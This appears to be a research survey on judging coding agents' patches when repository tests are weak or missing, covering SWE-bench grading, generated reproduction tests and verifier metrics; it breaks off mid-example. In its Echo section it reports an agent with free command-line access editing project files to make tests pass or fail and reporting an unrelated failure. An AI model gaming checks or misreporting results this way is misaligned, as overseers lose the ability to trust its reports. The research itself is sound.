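# Generated Tests and Learned Verifiers for Judging Code Fixes in Repositories Without Adequate Tests

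## When can a repository's own tests not decide whether a fix is correct?

A coding agent is a program in which a large language model reads a software project's files, edits them and runs commands to carry out a programming task. Much of the research on these agents concerns issue resolution. An issue is a written report of a bug or a requested change, filed with the project's repository (its source files and their history). The agent responds with a patch, the set of code edits it offers as a fix. A verifier is any procedure that scores or accepts a patch. Developers normally use the repository's tests as the verifier. These are short programs that run a piece of the code and compare the outcome with the one the developers expect. This works only if a relevant test exists, runs, and separates correct patches from wrong ones. Where it doesn't work, researchers use substitutes, such as tests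 that a language model writes from the issue, or trained models that score a patch by reading it.

### From bug report to verdict

Django, a Python web framework, has a form widget for choosing dates. According to one issue, the widget crashed with an overflow error when a request contained a very large year, month or day. Django's developers fixed the crash and added a test for it in a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project. The fix that a project's maintainers merge is called the reference patch.

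SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark whose design most later collections copy, turns such histories into exercises. Each exercise starts from the repository as it was just before the merge. The agent gets this old code and the text of the issue, but never sees the developers' tests. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025) reports that roughly 90,000 pull requests in 12 repositories yielded 2,294 exercises.

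Once the agent submits a patch, the benchmark software applies it to the old code and runs two groups of these withheld tests. A fail-to-pass test fails on the buggy code and passes once someone has fixed the bug correctly; for the date widget, such a test submits an enormous date. A regression test (also called pass-to-pass) passes before the fix and must still pass after it, so it guards behavior that the issue gives no reason to change. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, the 2024 announcement of a 500-task subset that software engineers had screened, a patch must succeed on both groups. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Master*, state the rule formally. In slightly simplified notation:

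Resolved(p) = 1 if every test in U_fail ∪ U_pass passes on the code with patch p applied, and 0 otherwise.

U_fail is the set of fail-to-pass tests, and U_pass is the set of regression tests. A patch that passes 300 tests and fails one scores zero.

An issue that nobody has fixed yet usually has no fail-to-pass test, because developers tend to write that test along with the fix. When the agent starts work, the repository typically contains only tests that pass despite the bug. Jiang and colleagues use this to distinguish issue resolution from older research on automated program repair, which starts from a test that triggers the bug.

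Even with both groups in place, the tests can misjudge a fix to the date widget. The developers' test requires the exact string "0-0-0" for an oversized date, but the issue never mentions that string. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that a patch could instead return the submitted values, as the widget already does with other invalid dates. That patch would stop the crash but fail the test. Tests can be too narrow, as here, or so weak that wrong patches pass. A repository may also have no test for the bug, or be impossible to build and run.

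### No test for the bug

Most fixes come without tests. In *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) found tests for only 28.11% of resolved issues in GitHub projects with more than 500 stars, a rough measure of popularity. At Google, 39% of human-written fixes for null-pointer exceptions, a common type of bug, included a test change in 2024, according to *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (2026).

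Agents add untested code to repositories. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) covers 4,387 agent-written pull requests that change Java or Python code, and 50.4% of them touch no test. Maintainers merged 77% of those, compared with 62% of the pull requests with test changes, so a missing test evidently did not prevent acceptance, though small, safe edits may explain part of the difference. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026) shows that the share of agents' pull requests that touch a test file rose from 31% to 52% during 2025. Many projects that people build largely by prompting a model have no tests. *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?* (2026) reports that 52.8% of 335 such repositories contain any test file.

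These figures also affect how far we can trust the research on substitutes. Researchers need withheld tests to measure a verifier's accuracy, so they study issues that have them. For instance, *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) includes a pull request only if it adds or changes tests. Most issues have no such tests, so estimates of a verifier's accuracy on them are mostly extrapolated from the issues that do.

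### Tests that accept wrong patches

The fix for another Django issue had to give the database password to the PostgreSQL client through an environment variable, which can hold only text. The reference patch converts the password to text first, but the developers' test uses only one password, which is already text. As a result, 25 submitted patches without the conversion passed the test, although they fail when the password is a number.

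Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, who describe this case, searched for others like it throughout SWE-bench Verified. They took 11,041 patches that the benchmark had already accepted from the top 30 systems on its leaderboard, then strengthened the tests in two stages, with the model GPT-5 writing the code:

- In the first stage GPT-5 wrote new tests from the issue, the reference patch and the existing tests, and loosened any that copied incidental details of the reference patch. It then added tests for lines connected to the edited code that no test had yet reached.
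- In the second stage it wrote plausible but wrong variants of the reference patch that slipped past the tests, followed by further tests to catch those variants.

The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the accepted patches, or 19.78%. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, putting it in fifth place. Running more lines of code contributed little to these changes. It raised the number of tasks on which at least one accepted patch failed from 190 to 198, whereas the wrong variants raised it to 251. A test can run a faulty line and still pass if its oracle, the part that specifies the correct result, doesn't check the faulty value.

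Tests added to strengthen a suite may fit the reference patch too closely. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand, found 53 with such tests, and corrected them before computing the 19.78%. Excluding those 53 tasks reduces the rejections to 1,683, which is still about 15% of the accepted patches from leading systems.

Part of the weakness comes from the benchmark software. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the fixing pull request modified, according to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025). Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) report that study's counts in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*. Running all the developers' tests exposed 68 of 877 accepted patches as wrong. Generated tests flagged 260 of the 877 as suspicious because their behavior differed from that of the reference patches. Human reviewers examined 77 of the suspicious patches,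 judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51. A difference from the reference patch is therefore a reason to examine a patch further, but the issue is often too vague to determine whether the patch is correct.

The rate of wrong patches among those that pass the tests is higher still for a small model. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined patches that a 9-billion-parameter model wrote for SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 tasks for training agents. Of 1,854 distinct patches that passed the tests, 26.1% were wrong and another 37.3% remained undetermined. They counted a patch as wrong only if two models judged it incorrect and a script then showed that it broke something the old code did properly, so the 26.1% leaves out patches that fix only part of the bug.

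Reading tests seems to uncover fewer weak ones than trying to get wrong fixes past them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a July 2026 audit of the harder benchmark SWE-bench Pro, found that human reviewers gave low test coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the 731 public tasks, and a pipeline of agents did so in 4.1%. Yet on a sample of 150 Pro tasks, Yu and colleagues' strengthened tests cut systems' scores by an average of 16 percentage points, slightly more than on Verified.

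### Tests that reject correct patches

Developers write tests to confirm their own fix, so the tests can depend on details specific to that fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two typical cases. The tests for one issue in the code checker pylint import a function, `get_annotation`, which the reference patch introduced and the issue never names. Any fit without a function of that name fails at the import. For an issue in the mathematics library SymPy, the original pull request fixed three bugs, and the agent is told about only one but must pass tests for all three.

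OpenAI had engineers review 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found material faults in 59.4%. The tests enforced particular implementation details in 35.5% of the reviewed tasks and checked for unrequested functionality in 18.8%. Because OpenAI chose tasks that a model kept failing, 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty tasks the engineers found mean that at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty.

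Aggarwal and Hu estimated how many tasks in whole benchmarks have tests that are too narrow. They gave two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each task's issue and tests without the reference patch, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They counted a task as too narrow when both models labeled it that way. On tasks already known to be narrow or sound, this method flagged 89% of the narrow ones and 4% of the sound ones. Across the full benchmarks, it flagged 23% of Verified and 35% of Pro.

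Aggarwal and Hu then had Claude loosen the tests of the flagged Verified tasks and re-ran 2,186 patches that had failed, of which 61% now passed. Some of these patches may still be wrong, because loosening lets patches through even when the original tests were fine. When the same loosening was applied to tasks that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. The gap between 61% and 29% is better evidence of narrow tests than the 61% alone.

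SWE-bench Verified's tests accept some wrong fixes and reject some correct ones. Stronger tests would lower the leading systems' scores by 14.56 points on average, and looser ones would raise them by up to 12 points. These errors partly cancel in a leaderboard average, so the average can look about right even when many individual verdicts are wrong. They don't cancel for a maintainer judging a single patch or a model that learns from each verdict separately.

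Training collections receive less scrutiny than benchmarks. Of the 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks whose tests Zhang and colleagues judged, 55% had a test that rejects correct patches. In the sample of original tasks they used for training, the share was 74% among tasks that their 9-billion-parameter model never solved and 20% among those it sometimes solved. Much of the apparent difficulty therefore comes from faulty grading. To check this, they added the missing requirement to some of the issues. The model then solved those tasks in an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts, and its successes on one task rose from zero to seven.

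A collection usually admits a task if the fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the reference patch. This check shows that one patch can pass, but not that other correct patches would pass or that wrong ones would fail. In *Arctic-SWE* (2026), 84.7% of candidate training tasks passed this standard check, and only 42.0% of those passed a further check of test quality. The most common fault varied by collection. Tests were mostly too loose in Scale-SWE, which relies on a single test per task, while in SWE-rebench slightly more were too strict than too loose.

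### Repositories that will not build

Before running a repository's tests, someone has to install the right versions of the programming language, libraries and tools, usually inside a container, which is an isolated software environment that behaves the same on every machine. Old projects depend on packages that have since changed or disappeared. In *SWE-Compass* (2025), scripts that read each project's configuration files produced a working environment for about 2% of pull requests, and repairs by 30 experts raised that to about 8%.

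Language models do far better, though the rate depends heavily on the sample and on what counts as success. In *Multi-Docker-Eval* (2025), models configured 17% to 38% of repositories, with success defined as a fail-to-pass test behaving as it should. *HerAgent* (2026) required only that the environment build and at least one group of tests run. Its agent succeeded on 110 of 122 repositories in one set, 41 of 50 in another and 34 of 40 in a third. *EnvAgent* (2026) reports an average of 43.5 working environments out of 54, compared with 23.5 for the general-purpose agents Codex and Claude Code.

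Specialized agents now build around four in five of the repositories in small curated sets, but losses are heavier at scale. Badertdinov and colleagues started the building stage with about 21,000 repositories and finished with 3,617, although some dropped out for reasons other than failed builds, such as unclear issues or tests whose results changed from run to run. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) add in *Dockerless* that private, enterprise and legacy code often lacks a reproducible environment, and we can learn little about such code from public samples.

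Even when a repository builds successfully, its recorded test results can be wrong. Wu and colleagues cite an audit in which fixing the software that reads test logs, without changing any tests, altered the recorded results of 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified.

### What a substitute has to do

A verifier can replace the tests both when choosing a patch and when training a model. When an agent produces several patches for a live issue, the verifier picks the one that goes to the maintainers. In training, it can filter trajectories, which are the full records of an agent's reasoning, commands and edits, and developers train a model to imitate the ones it keeps. Its score for each attempt can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

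Choosing a patch, filtering trajectories and rewarding a model place different requirements on a verifier. When choosing, it only has to rank a correct patch first among candidates for the same issue. A filter that keeps the best trajectories from a large pool compares patches for unrelated issues, so a score of 0.8 has to mean about the same thing on an easy issue as on a hard one. Errors in a reward recur over thousands of attempts, and the model learns them. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which the issue asked for a deprecation warning without specifying its wording, but the withheld test required the developers' exact sentence. All eight attempts added a warning. Two matched the sentence and earned the reward, while four others missed it only because of their wording.

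The jobs also differ in their inputs. Most training tasks have a reference patch because researchers mine the tasks from merged pull requests, but a live issue never has one because the fix has yet to be produced. A verifier that compares candidates with a reference patch can therefore help train an agent but cannot choose among patches for a live issue. The same is true of the test-strengthening method of Yu and colleagues.

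Substitutes come in three families:

- With generated tests, a language model reads the issue and writes a reproduction test, one meant to fail because of the bug, which then runs on each candidate patch.
- An execution-free verifier is a model that scores a patch without running the code or its tests.
- A hybrid verifier combines test results with a model's score.

Generated tests can check a fix when nobody has written a test for the bug, but they need a repository that builds, while execution-free verifiers can be used without one.

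### Measuring a verifier on six patches

Suppose an agent writes six patches for one issue. A verifier gives each patch a score between 0 and 1, its estimated probability that the patch is correct. The withheld tests determine which patches count as correct.

| Patch | Verifier's score | Withheld tests |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | correct |
| B | 0.94 | wrong |
| C | 0.92 | wrong |
| D | 0.88 | correct |
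| E | 0.86 | wrong |
| F | 0.82 | wrong |

**Pass@K** is the share of issues for which at least one of K candidate patches is correct. **Best@K** is the share solved when the verifier picks one of the K patches. This issue counts as solved under Pass@6, because A and D are correct, and under Best@6, because the verifier's top choice is A. A random pick would succeed one time in three. Best@K can never exceed Pass@K, and the difference between them is the most that a better verifier could add. The agent of Song and colleagues solved 61.4% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per issue and 70.8% when a verifier picked from eight. Its Pass@8 was 76.2%, so the verifier achieved about 64% of the possible improvement over a single attempt.

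**False acceptance and false rejection.** Picking the top patch needs no threshold, but filtering often does. If the verifier accepts every patch that scores 0.9 or more, it accepts A, B and C and rejects D. B and C are wrong, so they are false acceptances, and D is correct, so it is a false rejection. Studies report false acceptances as either of two rates, which are easy to confuse. One is the share of wrong patches that the verifier accepted, here two of four, or 50%, and the other is the share of accepted patches that are wrong, here two of three, or 67%. The 19.78% from Yu and colleagues is a share of accepted patches.

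**AUC** is the chance that the verifier scores a random correct patch above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Two correct and four wrong patches make eight pairs. A outscores all four wrong patches and D outscores two, so AUC is 6/8, or 0.75. If A and B swapped scores, AUC would fall only to 0.625, but the top choice would be wrong and the issue would count as unsolved under Best@6.

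**Calibration error.** A calibrated verifier is right about 90% of the time when it says 0.9. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort the patches into groups with similar scores, take the gap between the average score and the share of correct patches in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |average score in g − share correct in g|

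where n_g is the number of patches in group g and N the total. Here A, B and C average 0.947 and D, E and F average 0.853, while one patch in three is correct in both groups. The gaps are 0.61 and 0.52, and the ECE is 0.57. The verifier ranked the best patch first and was still wildly overconfident. Subtracting 0.57 from every score would bring the ECE down to about 0.05 and leave the order, Best@6 and AUC exactly as they were. Good ranking is enough for choosing one patch among six. A maintainer who wants to know whether to merge that patch without reading it needs calibration as well.

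All of these measures treat the withheld tests as the truth, and Wu and colleagues caution that labels derived from tests inherit the tests' errors. If patch B were correct but a narrow test had rejected it, the verifier would have made one false acceptance instead of the two in the table, and its AUC would be 0.89 instead of 0.75.

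## How does a language model turn a bug report into a test, and how often does it succeed?

A language model writes a reproduction test from the issue and the buggy code, without a fixed version to try it on. The first methods succeeded on fewer than 20% of issues. The best published methods now succeed on about 70% of a set of human-screened Python issues.

### One bug, from report to test

Django's messages framework stores short notices and shows them to the user on a later page. Each message can carry a text field called `extra_tags`. According to one issue, a message whose `extra_tags` is an empty string comes back from storage with the value `None`, Python's marker for a missing value. The reporter noticed the problem when a page template searched the field for a word and caused an error. *ReProAgent* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces this issue through its test generator of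 the same name.

The model first has to find the relevant code. Repositories in *SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024), the main benchmark for this task, average more than 1,500 files and 300,000 lines. The Django issue names a class, `MessageEncoder`, so a text search leads to the right file. ReProAgent can also query a graph of the repository's classes, functions and the calls between them to find code that the issue doesn't mention. The model finds the condition `if obj.extra_tags:` in the encoder. Python treats an empty string as false, so the encoder leaves out `extra_tags` when it is empty. When the decoder rebuilds the message, the missing field gets its default value, `None`.

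A model can write a working test even if it guesses the bug's location wrong, because the test only has to trigger the faulty line, whereas a fix has to change it. On SWT-Bench's human-screened subset, ReProAgent produced a working test for 85.3% of the issues where it located the bug correctly and 60.8% of those where it didn't.

Next the model works out the correct result, which becomes the test's oracle. For the message bug this is easy, since an empty string should stay an empty string. Other issues contain only a symptom or a fragment of code. *Issue2Test* (Nashid, Pradel and colleagues, 2025) has the model propose several possible causes and write a separate test for each.

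The test also has to run inside the project, with its imports, settings and test framework. Generators usually show the model existing tests to copy from. Issue2Test instead has the model write testing guidelines for the project from what it learned in training, which works for famous projects and may not for private ones. Condensed and with the names changed, ReProAgent's test for the message bug looks like this:

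```python
def test_empty_tags_survive_storage():
    original = Message(10, "Hello", extra_tags="")
    stored = MessageEncoder().encode(original)
    restored = MessageDecoder().decode(stored)
    assert restored.extra_tags == ""
```

The generator then runs the test on the buggy code in a container. Benchmarks supply the command for this, but in an ordinary repository the model has to infer it from the documentation and configuration files. In *Echo*, Fei, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that an agent with free command-line access took shortcuts. It edited project files to make the test pass or fail, or ran the entire test suite and reported an unrelated failure. They now instruct the agent to run only the new test and edit nothing, though it sometimes installs packages anyway.

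The model revises any test that passes on the buggy code, because that test does not reproduce the bug. When a test fails, the model still has to compare the failure with the report. The message test fails at its last line because the value is `None`, as the reporter described, so ReProAgent keeps it.

### Failing for the wrong reason

Another Django issue concerns fields with a fixed list of choices, each with a stored value and a display label. A method that returns the label no longer behaved as expected in subclasses. Issue2Test's test defines a parent class with two choices and a subclass that adds a third, stored as "C" and labeled "output3". It then looks up the label of "C" through the subclass.

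The first version of this test crashed before it could check this, because the new class didn't belong to any of Django's installed applications. The test failed on the buggy code, as a reproduction test should, but it would have failed in the same way on the fixed code, so anyone using it to check patches would have rejected every correct one. The model classified the crash as a setup error and registered the class. Nashid and colleagues show that the revised test reproduced the reported bug, in which the method returned "C" instead of "output3".

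Much of a generator's success comes from this cycle of running, reviewing and revising. With the open model Qwen3-Coder, ReProAgent succeeded on 60.05% of the issues in the screened subset. When Zhang, Zheng and colleagues removed the cycle, the rate fell to 22.86%. Removing the search for the bug, the analysis of its cause or the planning of the test alone lowered the rate by only two to four percentage points. Successful tests needed 1.29 rounds of feedback on average, and 90% needed no more than five.

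### How the benchmarks score a test

SWT-Bench turns SWE-bench around. The agent writes tests instead of a patch, and the reference patch serves to check them. For a set of generated tests T, a buggy repository R and a reference patch X, the rule is:

Success(T) is 1 if at least one test in T fails on R and every test in T passes on R with X applied, and 0 otherwise.

Mündler and colleagues dropped 311 SWE-bench tasks in which the reference patch didn't reliably pass the developers' tests. Most studies use one of two subsets, SWT-Bench Lite (276 issues) or SWT-Bench Verified (433 issues from the human-screened SWE-bench Verified).

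The benchmark also reports change coverage, which measures how much of the code that the reference patch changed the new tests actually run:

Change coverage = (removed lines that T runs + added lines that T runs) / (all executable lines removed or added)

A removed line counts as covered if T runs it in the old code, and an added line if T runs it in the patched code. A test can have high change coverage without reproducing the bug. Suppose a fix for the message bug replaces the one faulty condition. A test that stores a message tagged "urgent" runs both the old and the new condition, so its change coverage is 100%. But both versions store the "urgent" tag correctly, so the test passes on the buggy code. *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026), which extends the benchmark to more programming languages, shows that this is common. The average change coverage of unsuccessful tests was above zero for every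 combination of method and model.

TDD-Bench Verified applies the same fail-then-pass rule to 449 issues, also from SWE-bench Verified. It runs only the new or changed tests, while SWT-Bench runs the whole files that contain them, so on SWT-Bench an unrelated failure in the same file can count against a generated test. The scores usually differ little. *Execution-Feedback Driven Test Generation from SWE Issues* (Ahmed and Shinnar, 2025) reports that the generator e-Otter++ scored 52.5% on SWT-Bench Lite with TDD-Bench's software and 50.7% with SWT-Bench's own. *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026) also describes results on the two benchmarks as generally consistent. Both benchmarks cover only Python.

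A successful test passes on one correct fix, the reference patch, but may still fail on others. A live issue has no reference patch, so the generator has to estimate whether its test would pass on a correct fix. The main designs differ in how they make this estimate.

### From ranking guesses to testing the test

LIBRO, published in 2023, was the first method to use a language model for general bug reproduction. It has the model write many tests for the same report (50 in the original study, on Java bugs), turns them into runnable code and ranks them. On SWT-Bench Lite in 2024, LIBRO with GPT-4 succeeded on 15.2% of issues, compared with 5.8% for a simple request to GPT-4. Mündler and colleagues also gave the task to SWE-Agent, an agent designed to fix bugs, which succeeded on 16.7%, or 19.2% when instructed to run its tests before finishing. Nashid and colleagues list these figures, but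 LIBRO and SWE-Agent score about one percentage point lower in later comparisons.

Part of the difficulty in 2024 was formatting. The standard format for code changes requires exact line numbers and exact copies of the surrounding code, and GPT-4 produced a usable change in only 48% of cases. Mündler and colleagues devised a more forgiving format in which the model gives a whole function and roughly where it belongs. LogicStar, a company that helped develop the benchmark, reports in *Introducing the SWT-Bench Leaderboard!* (2024) that this format alone nearly tripled the number of issues that models reproduced.

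**Issue2Test** relies on the model to judge why a test failed. After each run, the model classifies the outcome as a compilation error, a crash or a failed assertion, and states whether the issue explains it. If the issue does explain it, the test becomes a candidate. Otherwise, the model repairs the test, or rewrites it if it passed, for up to 20 rounds. The model then ranks the candidates and picks one.

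How well this works depends on how well the model recognizes a relevant failure. For one issue in Sphinx, a program that generates documentation, the model decided that the test's failure matched the issue and stopped, but the assertion still failed after the developers' fix. Ahmed and Shinnar measured how often a similar check by GPT-4o goes wrong. Of the 176 tests it approved from an earlier generator, 49 (28%) did not go from failing before the fix to passing after it. It also misjudged 128 of the 449 tests that developers had written for the same benchmark, concluding that they failed for the wrong reason.

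**AssertFlip**, a 2025 tool, first has a model write a test that passes on the buggy code, on the assumption that models are better at writing passing tests than failing ones. This test records the wrong behavior, so for the message bug it would assert that the restored value is `None`. A passing run shows that the imports, settings and calls all work. AssertFlip then inverts the assertion, so the test fails because of the value it checks rather than its setup, and a model reviews the result.

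*A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (Filippelli, Taherkhani et al., 2026) compared AssertFlip with OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent, using GPT-5-mini for both. AssertFlip produced 263 tests, of which 17.1% failed the benchmark's check. OpenHands produced 464, of which 39.2% failed. OpenHands delivered more working tests, 282 against 218, but also four times as many bad ones. AssertFlip may well be the better choice for a maintainer who would reject a patch based on a single test, because having no test is less harmful than having a misleading one.

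**e-Otter++** runs its tests on fixes that may be wrong. It starts with ten candidate tests, each from a different prompt. Five prompts vary the code the model sees, and the other five rewrite the issue first. Rewriting can help when the issue is misleading. One SymPy report included a snippet that used NumPy, a separate library missing from the test environment. The model used NumPy in its test too, so the test could not run. Deleting the snippet from the issue avoided the mistake.

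To choose among the ten tests, e-Otter++ takes 40 candidate patches from another program, Agentless, and keeps the five most frequent. It runs every test on the buggy code and on each of the five patched versions. The selection then follows fixed rules:

- Keep the tests that fail on the buggy code and pass with at least one candidate patch. If there are none, keep all ten.
- Among the tests that went from failing to passing, prefer those that failed at an assertion over those that failed in another way, and put tests that crashed last.
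- If several remain, pick the one that runs the largest share of the lines that the candidate patches changed.

Even a wrong patch can help identify a bad test, because a test that crashes on a missing import will fail whichever candidate patch is applied. On TDD-Bench Verified with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, choosing a test by coverage alone succeeded on 47.4% of issues, and filtering the tests with candidate patches first raised this to 63.0%. At least one of the ten tests was good for 71.7% of issues, so filtering came fairly close to the best possible result.

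**Echo** uses a candidate patch to improve a single test instead of choosing from a pool of tests. It converts the repository into a graph of files, pieces of program structure and passages of documentation. The model searches this graph and rewrites its query if it judges the results insufficient. It collects the code most relevant to the issue and three existing tests to imitate. When it writes the test, it also sees one candidate patch supplied by a separate program.

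Once the model accepts a failure as matching the issue, Echo applies the candidate patch and runs the test again. If the test still fails, the model gets the log and up to two more tries. This second check raised the success rate on SWT-Bench Verified from 59.12% to 66.28%. It added successful tests for 44 issues and lost them for 13. Some losses are expected because the candidate patch may be wrong. Of the 278 tests that passed with the candidate patch on the first attempt, only 205 were successful by the benchmark's rule, so about one in four passed despite being bad. The patch and the test may, for example, rest on the same misreading of the issue.

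**ReProAgent** doesn't use a candidate patch. It works in four stages, finding the bug, explaining its cause, planning the test, and then writing and revising it. Each stage produces a written result for the next to use. For the message bug, the second stage produces a report with the faulty condition, the path from storage to the missing value, and the steps that trigger the bug. The plan then specifies the setup, input and assertion. In the last stage, the model compares the issue, the test and the observed failure with one another, and ReProAgent accepts the test only if all three agree.

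The methods described so far differ in how they use existing models. *SWE-Tester* (2026) instead trains open models on tests that developers wrote in past pull requests. Earlier training efforts mostly produced standalone scripts that reproduce a bug, or depended on proprietary models. SWE-Tester trains models to write unit tests, which a project can keep in its test suite. However, a model trained on developers' tests may learn to write tests that fit one particular fix too closely.

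### Success rates

The table lists the share of issues for which each method produced a successful test. Rates can be compared only within a column because the subsets differ in difficulty. For example, with the same model, ReProAgent scores 12 points higher on SWT-Bench Verified than on Lite.

| Method | Model | Date | SWT-Bench Lite | SWT-Bench Verified | TDD-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
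| LIBRO | GPT-4 | 2024 | 15.2% | – | – |
| SWE-Agent, told to run its tests | GPT-4 | 2024 | 19.2% | – | – |
| Issue2Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2025 | 32.9% | – | – |
| AssertFlip | GPT-4o | 2025 | 38.0% | 45.5% | – |
| e-Otter++ | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | August 2025 | 52.5% | 62.1% | 63.0% |
| Echo | Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2026 | – | 66.3% | – |
| OpenHands | GPT-5-mini | by July 2026 | 38.0% | 62.4% | – |
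| ReProAgent | GPT-5-mini | July 2026 | 58.4% | 70.3% | – |

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues supply the figures for AssertFlip and OpenHands, and Fei and colleagues the one for e-Otter++ on SWT-Bench Verified.

ReProAgent's 70.3% appears to be the highest rate for a published method as of late 2026. The public leaderboard also ranks systems such as L\*Agent v1, for which Fei and colleagues could find no description, so the top entry there may be higher. ReProAgent's lead over earlier work is smaller than in its own comparison, which leaves out Echo and the stronger version of e-Otter++. With those included, the lead is 4 points on Verified and 6 on Lite. ReProAgent's rates also cover only 431 of the 433 Verified issues and 267 of the 276 Lite ones. Counting the missing issues as failures lowers the rates to 70.0% and 56.5%.

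Most rows differ in both method and model, so it is hard to attribute a difference in score to the method alone. ReProAgent and OpenHands are compared using the same model, and ReProAgent leads by 7.9 points on Verified and 20.4 on Lite. The Verified lead is probably more reliable, because OpenHands' score there comes from the public leaderboard, while Zhang, Zheng and colleagues ran OpenHands on Lite themselves.

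The model matters at least as much as the procedure. ReProAgent's rate on Verified ranges from 52.7% with the open model GLM-4.6 to 70.3% with GPT-5-mini. Filippelli and colleagues found that 91.8% of OpenHands' tests failed the check with the older GPT-4o-mini, compared with 39.2% with GPT-5-mini. All the results in the table come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5-mini is a small model, so the same procedures would probably do better with the strongest models of late 2026.

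Cost and success are only loosely related. ReProAgent costs about $0.14 per issue on average, Echo $1.54, and e-Otter++ $2.75 including its candidate patches, though much of the difference comes from model prices. Costs also vary widely between issues. Echo's median was $0.86, but its most expensive issue cost $33.40.

### Which bugs resist reproduction

Filippelli and colleagues examined 435 generated tests that failed SWT-Bench's check. Two of the researchers independently labeled each test from its error log, and a third settled disagreements.

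| What went wrong | Tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The environment stopped the test from running | 120 | The test runner rejects a command-line option |
| Wrong use of a library | 101 | The test loads data into a database table that it never created |
| Steps that do not trigger the bug | 65 | The test replaces a drawing function instead of checking the drawn image |
| Wrong assertion | 58 | The test demands an empty list where other results are also correct |
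| Wrong input or stand-in object | 35 | A fake output stream behaves differently from a real one |
| Wrong output format | 26 | The test expects two names in the opposite order |
| Misread requirement | 19 | The test ignores the part of Django that the issue concerns |
| No test, or a wrong file path | 11 | The agent submits a task list instead of a test |

More than half of these tests failed for mechanical reasons, but the weakest combination, OpenHands with GPT-4o-mini, accounts for 81 of the 120 environment failures. With GPT-5-mini, 39 of the 227 bad tests across the two tools were environment failures, while 91 had the wrong steps, assertion or input. Misread requirements were slightly more common with GPT-5-mini. A test that crashes immediately stops before anyone can see whether the model misunderstood the issue. For one Django issue, GPT-4o-mini's test stopped at a missing module,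 while GPT-5-mini's test ran but ignored a requirement.

In a small experiment, Filippelli and colleagues took 11 issues on which AssertFlip had failed and added a hint to each, such as a reminder to check the assertion against every valid output. The new tests succeeded for 7 of the 11. The hints worked in all 5 cases with a wrong assertion or stand-in object, but in only 2 of the 6 where the model had misused a library. In one failure, a bug about deleting browser cookies, the model still couldn't set up the web framework correctly, since a reminder to understand a library doesn't supply the missing knowledge. The hints also named the library or output that had caused the trouble, which a user wouldn't know before the test failed.

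Some projects are consistently harder than others. Echo and ReProAgent each reproduced 22 of the 24 scikit-learn issues in SWT-Bench Verified. On the 28 Sphinx issues, Echo reproduced 13 and ReProAgent 6. Issue2Test failed on all 11 Sphinx issues in SWT-Bench Lite. Five of its tests crashed, one ran into an incompatible extension, and three failed both before and after the fix. The software environment would not build for the other two issues.

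One Sphinx issue that Echo did solve suggests why Sphinx is difficult. The reporter saw that a documentation page built by Sphinx showed a default value as `<MyEnum.ValueA: 10>` instead of `MyEnum.ValueA`. A test that followed the report literally would have to build the documentation and inspect the page, and it could fail at many points along the way. Echo's test instead calls only the function that formats the value and checks the text it returns. Bugs seem harder to reproduce when they appear only after a long chain of setup, files and output than when a single call with a known input triggers them.

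LogicStar reports no statistically significant correlation, across individual issues, between how hard a bug is to reproduce and how hard it is to fix. An agent may therefore write a correct patch for an issue but be unable to write a test that confirms it. Different methods also fail on different issues. Echo reproduced 33 issues in SWT-Bench Verified that AssertFlip, e-Otter++ and a system from Amazon all missed, and each of those three reproduced some that the others didn't.

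There is less evidence from projects outside the benchmarks. *Automated Generation of Issue-Reproducing Tests by Combining LLMs and Search-Based Testing* describes BLAST, a tool that combines a language model with an older technique that automatically searches through variations of a test. BLAST succeeded on 151 of 426 benchmark issues, or 35.4%. For three months, a bot also ran it in three open-source repositories whenever someone opened a pull request linked to an issue. It produced a reproduction test in 11 of 32 cases, nearly the same rate as on the benchmark, although the sample is small and the bot ran only after a developer had proposed a fix.

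## How well do generated tests separate correct fixes from wrong ones?

The benchmarks' fail-then-pass rule checks a generated test against only one fix, the reference patch. A test used as a verifier has to judge many other patches, including correct ones that fix the bug differently and wrong ones that only seem to fix it. Models write such tests much less reliably. In the largest comparison so far, tests from the top-ranked model rejected 89% of wrong patches but accepted only half of the correct ones.

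### A wrong fix that passes and a correct one that fails

Django's admin pages can show a JSON field, which holds structured data, as read-only text. According to one issue, the value `{"foo": "bar"}` appeared with single quotes, as Python prints it, instead of the double quotes that JSON requires. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, show the test that a generator wrote for this issue and a patch that a model revised until it passed. In shortened form:

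```python
# Generated test
shown = display_for_field({"foo": "bar"}, JSONField(), "-")
assert shown == '{"foo": "bar"}'

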